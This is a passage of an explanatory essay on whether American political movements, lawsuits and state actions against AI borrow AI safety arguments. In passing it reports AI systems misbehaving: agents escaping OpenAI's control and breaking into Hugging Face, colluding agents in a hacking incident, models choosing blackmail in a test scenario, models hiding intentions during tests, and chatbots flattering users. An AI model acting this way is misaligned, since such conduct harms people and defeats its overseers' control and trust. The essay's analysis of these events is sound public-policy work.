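Researchers and executives asked for a pause in training powerful AI in 2023. More than two years later, Food & Water Watch first called for a halt to data centers, on grounds of water and energy. Sanders introduced his bill five months after that and combined the two demands. The bill can look like it borrowed AI safety arguments for an existing campaign against data centers, but the demand for a pause in AI training is older than that campaign's call for a halt. Sanders may have used the fear of extinction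 to strengthen a fight over resources, or used a popular fight over resources to slow AI.

Nobody has yet answered the fear of catastrophe well enough to test whether the demand for a halt would survive. The bill would keep the halt in place after Congress had made AI safe, until the economic and local requirements were also met, so its sponsors clearly want more than safety. The complaint about electricity prices had a small test on March 4, when seven large technology companies pledged at the White House to limit the effect of their energy demand on ordinary Americans. Wenonah Hauter, who heads Food & Water Watch, dismissed the event as "hollow platitudes" and continued to demand a halt. A voluntary pledge is a weak concession, but a better offer may not satisfy her either, since she had also said it remained to be seen "if – not how –" the industry could ever operate acceptably.

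None of the sponsors' statements here denies the danger, though one announcement from Ocasio-Cortez's office left out human survival. Sanders was still raising the danger in September, when he asked the Associated Press whether anyone really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". His second bill is the best evidence that his concern is sincere, because it would do nothing for homeowners who want quiet streets.

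Food & Water Watch based its campaign against data centers on water, power and jobs from October 2025 until at least June 2026, so the charge that it borrowed AI safety arguments fails for most of the campaign. Since September it has used the fear of extinction mainly to support a ban on superintelligence, which would address that danger. The charge would be much stronger if Congress passed the ban and the group then cited extinction in a dispute over a data center for storing bank records.

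## Religious, nationalist and degrowth critics in their own words

Food & Water Watch came to fear superintelligence through concerns about water and electricity, while other critics did so through their beliefs about God, the nation or economic growth. These critics now sign letters and appear at events with researchers who fear human extinction, although many of the critics would oppose advanced AI even if it were safe.

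To sort their objections, suppose a company built an AI system that was more capable than any person, always stayed under its operators' control, and never helped anyone make a weapon. That would address fears about loss of control and misuse, but someone who thinks the machine is blasphemous would object as strongly as before. A worker who fears for her job might object more, because employers would trust a reliable machine with more of her work.

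### Religious objections

Joe Allen works on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. His 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, for which Bannon wrote the foreword, attacks transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Allen as placing AI development "among the most blasphemous endeavors". He thinks AI companies want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". He describes himself as a heterodox Christian rather than a fundamentalist, and thinks a committed atheist should be disturbed too.

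No engineer could satisfy him, because he would still object to a perfectly controlled superhuman machine as an idol. But his concern is plainly sincere. The book made the same complaint two years before Republicans began fighting one another over AI laws.

Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traces much of the right's unease about AI to the evangelical belief that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing should supersede them. He sees the central issue as "man's place in the cosmos". Researchers who expect machines to escape human control and displace humanity don't want that either, so the two groups would agree on a ban on superintelligence. They would probably disagree about a machine that outthinks everyone but still obeys people, which many safety researchers hope to build.

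Other religious critics ask for much less. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House to urge caution, but said they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and did not want to slow it. They asked people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Jeff Grenell, a signer who trains pastors, lets his students use AI for an outline but not for a manuscript, because he fears they will neglect the minds God gave them. Better models would make that problem worse, since good AI-written sermons are more tempting to use than bad ones. Still, Grenell's remedy is a classroom rule, and the ministers' letter is hard to describe as technopessimism.

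Bannon talks mostly about work and power, concerns that would remain even if the control problem were solved. By May 2026, he had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 2025 fight over the federal moratorium on state AI laws, he objected to letting "tech bros" go unregulated for a decade.

### The conference speeches

National conservatives put nation, religious tradition and family ahead of free markets. At their conference in Washington in September 2025, several speakers attacked the AI industry. One was Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who had written about extinction risk from AI for years, mostly for readers in the safety field. He also warned the conservatives that mass unemployment would lead to communism through a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen.

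Miller feared extinction first and later found conservative reasons to give a conservative audience, much as Amodei and his colleagues wrote about cleaning robots for engineers. The usual charge is the reverse, that people adopt AI safety arguments to serve aims they already had. Someone who heard only the speech could easily mistake Miller for a culture warrior who had taken up AI as a new subject.

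People who worry about AI safety then argued online over whether to ally with this movement. One participant drew eleven complaints from a report on the conference. The table sorts the complaints by what would happen to each if the perfectly controlled machine existed. The sorting is a matter of judgment, and a few could belong one row higher or lower.

| Effect of a perfectly controlled AI | Complaints |
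|---|---|
| Answers it | Technology will destroy humanity |
| Eases it | The race with China sacrifices children's future |
| Leaves it unchanged | Suppression of conservative ideas; addiction; sexualized chatbots; transhumanism as an affront to God; attacks on the Judeo-Christian faith; decline of thinking in schools and universities |
| Makes it worse | Mass unemployment; communism through a basic income; rule by unaccountable Silicon Valley elites |

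Only two of the eleven complaints depend much on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The complaint about elites comes close to being a third, because some safety researchers count a small group using AI to seize power as a catastrophe. An obedient superhuman machine would make such a seizure easier.

### The Humans First letter

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, organized the letter. The group's chair, the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, signed along with Bannon and Steinhauser. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and Jason Van Beek of the Future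 of Life Institute.

Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, more than half of the total, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Their case to Trump was mainly about security, though. The signers warn that AI systems can help, or soon will help, design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure and manipulate financial markets. They ask for the same care that governments take with nuclear materials and aircraft. Gizmodo quotes a longer list of threatened systems that includes elections and national defense.

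Most of these dangers are forms of misuse, and better engineering could reduce them. The letter also refers to threats to children, workers and the American "way of life", and the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* describes the group's fear that AI could eliminate livelihoods. Testing would do little about these threats. For example, a model that refuses every request for a bioweapon and passes the government's tests could still replace half of an accounting department.

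This mismatch is evidence against the charge of borrowing. A group that used bioweapons as an excuse to protect jobs or traditional life would ask for a measure that protected those things, such as a limit on replacing workers. Humans First asked for a remedy that fits the stated danger and would do little about its members' other grievances. However, the remedy would not cover models that companies use only internally, a gap it shares with the approval clause in Sanders's data-center bill.

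The signers also took a political risk. Axios reported that even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. Other writers on the right saw approval as a threat to speech. The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* raises that objection to the similar clause in Sanders's bill. Conservatives who trust Trump with this power would also be giving it to his successors.

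### Who started Humans First

Humans First started as a bipartisan project, and Alex McCoy, who defended broad coalitions against Leicht's criticism, organized for it on the left. In spring 2026 it named Kremer chair and announced that it would work only with conservative activists. The Dossier reported, with some glee, that the group's progressive staff would leave to form their own organization.

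Much of what the public knows about the origins of Humans First comes through hostile writers, though they cite larger news organizations. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, lent Humans First its start-up capital. It also cites Fox News Digital, which reviewed incorporation records that listed the center's staff as the first employees. The Dossier adds that the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats.

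If these reports are right, people concerned with catastrophe helped create Humans First, which now speaks to conservatives about Big Tech and American strength. So critics could say that the safety field borrowed populist arguments. Leicht wanted narrow groups that outsiders would not identify with AI safety, but opponents linked Humans First to the field within months and used the link to call the whole campaign fake.

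The start-up loan to Humans First shows that the Center for AI Safety wanted the group to exist, and it undercuts the description of the group as a spontaneous conservative uprising. It doesn't show that three dozen church leaders signed a letter they didn't believe, and Bannon had been attacking the industry without a loan from anyone. Knowing who paid for the organizing still helps readers judge how much grassroots support the letter represented.

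The group's next campaign made its purpose less clear. On July 18 it held protests in several states to oppose new data centers, which is a different demand from testing frontier models. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party helped organize one outside Chicago. Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, a congressional candidate affiliated with the same party, organized another and said that the ecological damage "alone" justified opposing data centers. By her own account, she would oppose them even if AI posed no danger. Fox found that few people attended five of the protests.

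Neither side of this dispute is open about its donors. Townhall's article reprints posts by the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit set up to support that agenda, does not disclose its donors, and neither does Build American AI, which favors rules the industry prefers.

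Transformer was harder on Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and lists transparency as its top AI issue. But the group would not name the donors behind at least $5.5 million it had passed to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Republican committee is called Defending Our Values and the Democratic one Jobs and Democracy, so the same network was raising money for AI safeguards under two names, each chosen to appeal to one party's concerns.

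### The Alliance for a Better Future

In 2026, family groups formed a larger conservative coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Axios reported that the alliance planned to spend "eight figures" (at least $10 million) on lobbying and advertising that year, but did not name the donors.

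The alliance calls itself "pro-innovation" and asks for guardrails, mainly to protect children and families. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accuses technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and the removal of state protections. Engineers could address some of the alliance's concerns by training a chatbot to refuse sexual conversations with a child, or to stop encouraging a teenager who talks about suicide. Training like this would not satisfy a parent who thinks no child should have a machine as a best friend, however well it behaves.

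The launch video ends by asking whether people will control AI or "is AI going to control us?" A researcher who fears a takeover would mean that literally, while a mother worried about her son's phone might mean that he can't put it down. Both could use the line, so it works like the vague words in Critch's conflationary alliances. Axios's account of the group's aims includes nothing about machines escaping human control.

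The charge of borrowing is stronger here than against Humans First, at least if AI safety means preventing catastrophes. Some of the members' demands are much older than chatbots. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, under an earlier name, was campaigning against pornography in the 1960s. That history doesn't make its worry about AI insincere, because sexualized chatbots are a new version of the harm it has always fought. But that harm is different from human extinction, and someone who donated to the group to prevent extinction would have misunderstood the video.

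### Degrowth and the Limits to AI Act

Critics on the left can draw on the degrowth movement, whose supporters want rich countries to deliberately shrink production and consumption. They can also draw on the steady-state movement. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), founded in the early 2000s, advocates an economy of stable size. Both movements wanted to limit the economy long before anyone proposed limiting AI.

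CASSE now proposes a Limits to AI Act. In *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026), Kirsten Stade introduces the act by discussing loss of control over AI. She cites the year's incidents with rogue AI agents and links them to an existential risk to humanity. She then turns to harms that are "already very real": energy and water use, air pollution and noise. She presents the act as a way to limit threats to both humanity and the natural world.

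Her figures show how fast data centers have grown. The largest in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some now draw as much as 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced plans for one of about 10 gigawatts. A company could meet some objections with cleaner power or more efficient chips, but it would have more trouble satisfying someone who objects to growth itself, because cheaper computing usually leads people to use more of it.

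Stade's article puts extinction before water, but a comment she left under an earlier CASSE article suggests that she did not borrow the extinction argument just because it was more frightening. She had once hoped that humanity might be "saved" by the depletion of cheap energy, which would have left too little for the data centers, but concluded that AI was moving too fast. She saw the energy shortage as a possible defense against AI, which would not have comforted an opponent who only wanted to save energy.

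The article she was commenting on, Dave Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, treats extinction as a serious risk and discusses it at length. Rollo explains the alignment problem, why a model might hide its intentions during a test, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself and becomes more capable each time. He gives several experts' estimates of extinction risk, from Yann LeCun's near zero to more than 95 percent for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. He discusses economic growth mostly at the beginning and the end, where he calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania".

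Rollo is less hostile to technology than his title suggests. He says that narrow AI, which is built for one task such as reading medical scans, already brings enormous benefits. He also sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which on June 10 became the first city to adopt a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that would match people in every kind of thinking, citing existential risk. A city can't stop an AI company, but calling for a moratorium addresses that risk far better than refusing a building permit.

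He makes at least one factual mistake, writing that 96 percent of models tested had developed a goal of survival. This seems to garble a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which particular models chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs of one contrived scenario. Even sincere allies can make technical findings look unreliable when they repeat them from memory.

Rollo observes that AGI would greatly increase productivity and therefore growth. If growth endangers the planet, a safe AGI that doubled the size of the economy would be a different kind of disaster. This thought experiment separates Rollo from the safety field more sharply than his article does. Some ecological economists go further and treat alignment as an economic problem too, since an aligned model owned by a company that must grow will still contribute to growth.

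In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, Michael Kwet, who wrote *Digital Degrowth*, argues that the data-center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is too weak because it leaves corporations in charge. A law could forbid them to build AI that spies on people, he says, but a later government could lift the ban and the spying tools would be ready to use. He also faults the bill for ignoring American companies' dominance over other countries' digital systems. He argues for common ownership without invoking the risk that AI could escape human control, and his case doesn't depend on that risk.

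### Critics who deny the danger

Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist turned critic of the industry, told Woolf that a large language model is "a statistical process applied to historical data" and that no such process could lead to human extinction. He thinks companies began talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product seem revolutionary. The only catastrophe he considers possible is mass unemployment leading to a violent revolution.

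His first argument is weak because describing how a model works doesn't settle what it can do. The agents that colluded in the 2026 hacking incident ran on models of the kind he describes. That incident was far from an extinction, but it makes "no way" hard to defend. His suspicion about fundraising is more plausible for some executives, but it can't explain Yudkowsky, who was warning about superhuman AI long before companies were selling language models.

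McNamee's denial of the danger doesn't suggest that he is borrowing safety arguments, because he doesn't use the danger to support his own demands. He objects to corporations having the benefits of personhood without the responsibilities, and to claims that one product can both act as a therapist and find a tumor. Critics like him show that people can attack the industry fiercely without warning of extinction. They would also be awkward partners in a campaign that relies on such warnings, because the companies could quote their denials against it.

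### Whether the alliance would survive a safe AI

Many of these groups already work together. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk. In September the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and scheduled Bannon, Sanders and the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, to speak. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Sanders called in his speech for an AI treaty with China as well as his ban on superintelligence.

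The online debate about the national conservatives showed the weak points of such an alliance. One skeptic thought that almost none of the eleven complaints were relevant to AI safety. He expected people who dislike technology to oppose much of what people in the field want, including research on making advanced AI safe. He also doubted that nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, would accept joint controls with China on computing power. He considered critics of biased algorithms closer allies. He thought this wing of the right had less influence than it seemed, because it had lost to its rivals over air strikes on Iran and visas for skilled workers.

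Others replied that allies needn't agree about everything. One was content with anyone who wanted companies to stop building AGI, whatever the reason, and thought other people could do the technical research. This is a sound answer for someone who wants a ban, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants companies to build advanced AI slowly and carefully, because Allen would object to that too.

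The alliance would almost certainly break up if someone built a safe superintelligence, because safety researchers would want to use it and most of the conservatives and the degrowth economists would still want to stop it. But by then the danger of losing control would have passed. The greater risk for people worried about catastrophe is that their allies leave before then, once they get something else they want.

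One participant in the debate thought many of the conservatives were annoyed that chatbots sided against them in the culture war, and predicted that they would change their position if the chatbots agreed with them. He trusted religious leaders more because he believed they held human dignity as a principle. An advantage of the theological objection is that a company cannot satisfy it by making its product friendlier to the critics' views.

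Trump had already offered conservatives a concession of this sort in July 2025, when he issued an executive order against "woke" AI alongside his AI Action Plan. Kremer still complained the next spring that the billionaires who had removed Trump from their platforms now wanted "unfettered power to develop dangerous AI technology", and she and Bannon went on to demand mandatory testing. This is only weak evidence that such concessions wouldn't satisfy them, since the order covered what the government buys and may not have changed how chatbots answer. It would be stronger evidence if they still demanded approval after the companies offered models that conservatives liked and the White House asked its allies to drop the demand.

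## Culture-war lawsuits and state investigations

Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI was one of several legal actions over what chatbots tell people about politics. In 2026 state attorneys general began suing OpenAI over suicides, shootings and AI agents that had escaped its control. Some of the people involved in these disputes never mentioned safety, which suggests the disputes were not a single campaign by politicians who found AI safety a convenient argument.

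Court filings are good evidence of what a plaintiff wants, because the plaintiff has to tell the court what to order. They are weaker evidence of why, because lawyers choose allegations that the law recognizes, which may not be the ones their client cares about most. The neighbors who fought student housing in Berkeley argued about noise because California's environmental law let them, and no one could tell from the complaint alone what else bothered them. A plaintiff may also ask for more than he expects to get, so that he has something to trade in a settlement. Demand letters and press releases are even less reliable, since no judge has to rule on them.

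### Rankings, censorship and "woke" AI

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Their chatbots had been asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* lists Bailey's demands: that the companies say whether they had trained their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, hand over internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and explain Trump's low ranking.

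Bailey described the problem as censorship, propaganda and the deception of consumers. His announcement uses the word "safe" only in "safe harbor", the federal protection for platforms that host other people's content, which he suggested the companies might lose. The magazine Reason accused him of investigating companies for failing to spread propaganda in Trump's favor. Bailey has since left office, and no lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed.

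*The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, an article in the newsletter Platformer, compares Bailey's demands with an earlier complaint about censorship. It reports that Representative Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Platformer pointed out that the two demands were logically opposite, since Bailey was an official trying to influence what chatbots produce and Jordan objected to officials doing that.

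Jordan's inquiry relates more directly to AI safety, because companies often use that term for training a model to refuse hateful or dangerous requests. If Biden's officials had encouraged such training, Jordan could have called it censorship. But he would then be opposing some safety work, and would have no reason to use safety arguments himself.

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, went further than a request for documents, though only for the government's own purchases. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Future contracts must include the principles, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to correct the problem may have to pay for its model's removal. A company can satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions and specifications it gives its model. National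 security systems may receive exceptions.

The order borrows the language of catastrophe, though it contains no form of the word "safety". Trump wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", meaning a threat to the accuracy of chatbots, not to humanity. He also complained about a model that had advised a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That example concerns the priorities a company gives its model, which also worry alignment researchers, but Trump's remedy was political neutrality. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

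In these disputes officials complained openly about politics, and Missouri kept its safety complaints separate. In August 2025 it joined more than 40 other states and territories in a letter to 12 AI companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* lists the recipients, which included all four companies that Bailey had accused of bias a few weeks earlier in separate letters about the presidential rankings.

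### How a dispute about content becomes one about a product

Bailey had a legal reason to talk about consumers. The First Amendment would make it very hard for a state to order a company to rank Trump higher, since the government generally may not dictate opinions. But Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral and secretly trains it to favor one party, he can argue that it has misled its customers. The complaint then concerns the company's promise about its product, even if the ranking provoked it.

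Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "balanced, accurate and safe for the whole family". An attorney general who dislikes the chatbot's answers about immigration collects fifty of them and alleges that the word "balanced" was false. Another attorney general finds that the chatbot told a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder, and alleges that "safe for the whole family" was false. Both could use the same statute, seek the same penalties and announce that they were protecting consumers from a defective product.

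The two cases would need very different evidence. Doctors broadly agree that hiding an eating disorder is dangerous for a child, so a court can judge Larkspur's answer by that standard. No similar standard exists for a balanced answer about immigration or the correct ranking of five presidents. Attorney General Bailey would have to persuade a judge that his own view was neutral or find internal records of a deliberate slant, which may be why he asked for records first.

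Consumer law also limits what a safety lawsuit can achieve. When a state sues a company for deception, the wrong is the difference between what the company promised and what it sold. The company can correct that by improving the product or by promising less. Someone worried about catastrophe would gain little if OpenAI stopped calling its models safe but kept training them the same way.

### Starbuck against Meta and Google

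Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta for defamation in 2025 because its AI had falsely connected him with the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol (Parvini, in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Meta settled that August. It also hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, as *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports. The advisory role was an odd remedy for a false statement about one person, and it gave Starbuck some influence over how Meta handles the much broader issue of political bias.

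In October 2025 Starbuck brought a similar case against Google in Delaware, seeking $15 million. He listed 22 statements that its AI had produced about him over about two months. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had shot a man in the leg, and that he had been at the Capitol. Google did not argue that any of this was true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and could not name anyone the statements had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

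On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Her opinion needs careful reading because the most striking evidence in it came from the chatbot. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and had told him that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he could not claim the chatbot routinely produced falsehoods and then rely on what it said about its own bias.

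Adams accepted the AI's confession for the time being, since Delaware judges at this stage ask only whether a claim is possible. She would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design, find the bias and report it accurately. This is unlikely, because language models readily invent answers to questions about themselves, but the time to test it is after both sides have exchanged evidence. The claim that Google built a biased model is still an allegation, and it is a mistake to cite the ruling as proof of it. Claims Journal (2026) noted that Adams also put off deciding the new legal questions the case raises.

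Starbuck's case against Google has a single count, for defamation. He alleges that Google called him a rapist, and he attributes this to political bias. His defamation claim did not need a theory of AI safety, so the case is not an example of a borrowed safety argument.

### Colorado's law and the suit against it

The left also treats some disputed political questions as consumer protection. A 2024 Colorado law titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence" required developers of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or medical care to take "reasonable care" against foreseeable risks of discrimination. Companies using such systems had to assess the systems' effects every year. The law treats biased decisions much as lawmakers often treat injuries from dangerous products.

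Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the state's AI Act took effect. The company said the law would force it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI told the court it would have to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's ideas about racial justice. xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, because the law could apply to a system used anywhere if it affected one Coloradan (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026)).

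The federal government soon joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Earlier that year, Attorney General Pam Bondi had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws so that companies could be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to a memo quoted in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups, yet exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

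In the Justice Department (2026) announcement, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of forcing companies to make "harmful products" that advance a far-left worldview. A colleague added that such laws threaten national and economic security. These statements were the closest the federal side came to a safety argument. The remedy it sought would have removed the state's rules without adding any test for harm. In court it claimed discrimination, so the talk of harmful products added force to the press release but had little bearing on the case.

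The law changed before the court ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement in late April after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser himself asked for more time. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that focuses on telling people when automated tools influence important decisions about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit, which was still pending at publication, delays it. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC expected the new law to make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

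Colorado's original law would count as AI safety under the broad conception but have little to do with it under the catastrophic one. Its supporters had older aims, since civil-rights groups were fighting hiring discrimination long before employers used AI. But biased hiring software causes the harm those groups had always opposed, and the law required companies to look for that harm, so supporters could argue for it without pretending to fear something else.

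### The states sue OpenAI

The states focused mainly on safety once they turned from political content to injuries. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides. Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026, and others followed in the fall.

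| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Main harms alleged | What the state wants done about AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June; request for an emergency order, September 28 | Harm to children, help with violence, concealed risks | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately | October 14 | Harm to minors, dangerous advice, false claims of safety | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
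| California | November 16 | Cyberattacks by AI agents outside OpenAI's control | Safe development and testing under a court order |

Oregon joined them on November 17. News From The States' *Oregon sues Open AI for more than $2B for child endangerment* (2026) describes a suit over danger to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. Attorney General Dan Rayfield announced it along with a broader child-safety initiative.

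The attorneys general come from both parties, though most are Republicans. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, counted seven Republicans among the eight who sued in October. The eighth was Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Republicans also led all 15 states that had opened an inquiry in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Rob Bonta of California and Rayfield are also Democrats, so if these suits are part of a culture war, both sides are suing the same company for similar reasons.

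#### Florida's request to stop new models

After a shooting killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and sued OpenAI and Altman in June. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the crime. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The case briefly went to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

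Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. By then the hacking incidents were public, and Altman had called for the industry to slow down. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier referring to OpenAI's "potentially civilization-ending endeavors" and presenting the order as the restraint the company seemed to be asking for. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had resigned that month and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

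Most of the motion's other demands concern how people use ChatGPT. Uthmeier wanted OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off the service, stop collecting young children's data without notice, stop pretending that ChatGPT has human qualities, and stop prompting users to continue a conversation. These demands fit the harms to children in his original suit, but they would not prevent the end of civilization. The demand for outside approval fits the later fear about uncontrolled models.

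The order of events also counts against the charge of borrowing. Uthmeier's lawsuit began as a case about children and violence, and he added the demand to halt AI training only after the incidents that made it plausible. OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models on the Friday before his Monday filing. He filed anyway, but OpenAI could end the pause on its own judgment, so it was a much smaller concession than accepting outside approval.

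Uthmeier's appeal to catastrophic AI risk is partly a courtroom tactic. Lawyers like to quote an opponent's own admissions because the opponent can hardly call them absurd, and Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes his claim that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the order he wanted. He could make this argument without believing that AI might end civilization. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) presented the motion to conservative readers as a reckoning that AI executives had asked for.

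The quotations also create a problem for Uthmeier's claim of deception, because OpenAI's leaders were hardly hiding the danger if they said publicly that their work might be catastrophic. Uthmeier can reply that a parent who sees ChatGPT advertised as reliable may never read an executive's warnings about superintelligence. The claims of negligence and public nuisance avoid this problem, because a company can be careless about a danger it has openly described. The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December.

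#### Eight suits with an alignment demand

The October suits combined even more complaints. In the Arizona case, which Zweifel-Keegan uses as a guide to the others, Mayes alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety and about how suitable ChatGPT is for teenagers. She also accuses the company of using flattery to make users dependent, selling an addictive product without adequate testing, and offering unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Finally, she alleges that OpenAI failed to secure the closed environments where it tests its models and concealed the resulting hacks from consumers.

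Other states added claims that their own laws allowed. Montana accused OpenAI of collecting children's data and precise locations without consent, and Iowa emphasized older residents, whose injuries can bring higher penalties there. West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the attorneys general took the chance to combine various concerns in each suit. They could also put the cases before local juries by filing separately.

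According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. This is one of the central demands of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. It is out of proportion to a complaint about bad medical advice, because a chatbot can harm a teenager without being able to improve itself.

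Movements with other aims usually borrow safety arguments, but here attorneys general cited ordinary injuries to seek protection against a catastrophic danger, along with age limits and penalties. Researchers worried about extinction might welcome such an order, but they would be relying on a judge in a consumer case to define human values and decide when a model has them. A vague order could stop useful research or be impossible to enforce, and it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

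Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, explained the states' decision to sue by saying they were not going to "hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, so it appeals to anyone with a demand that lawmakers have ignored, whatever the motive. On the day the states sued, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

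#### California and the escaped agents

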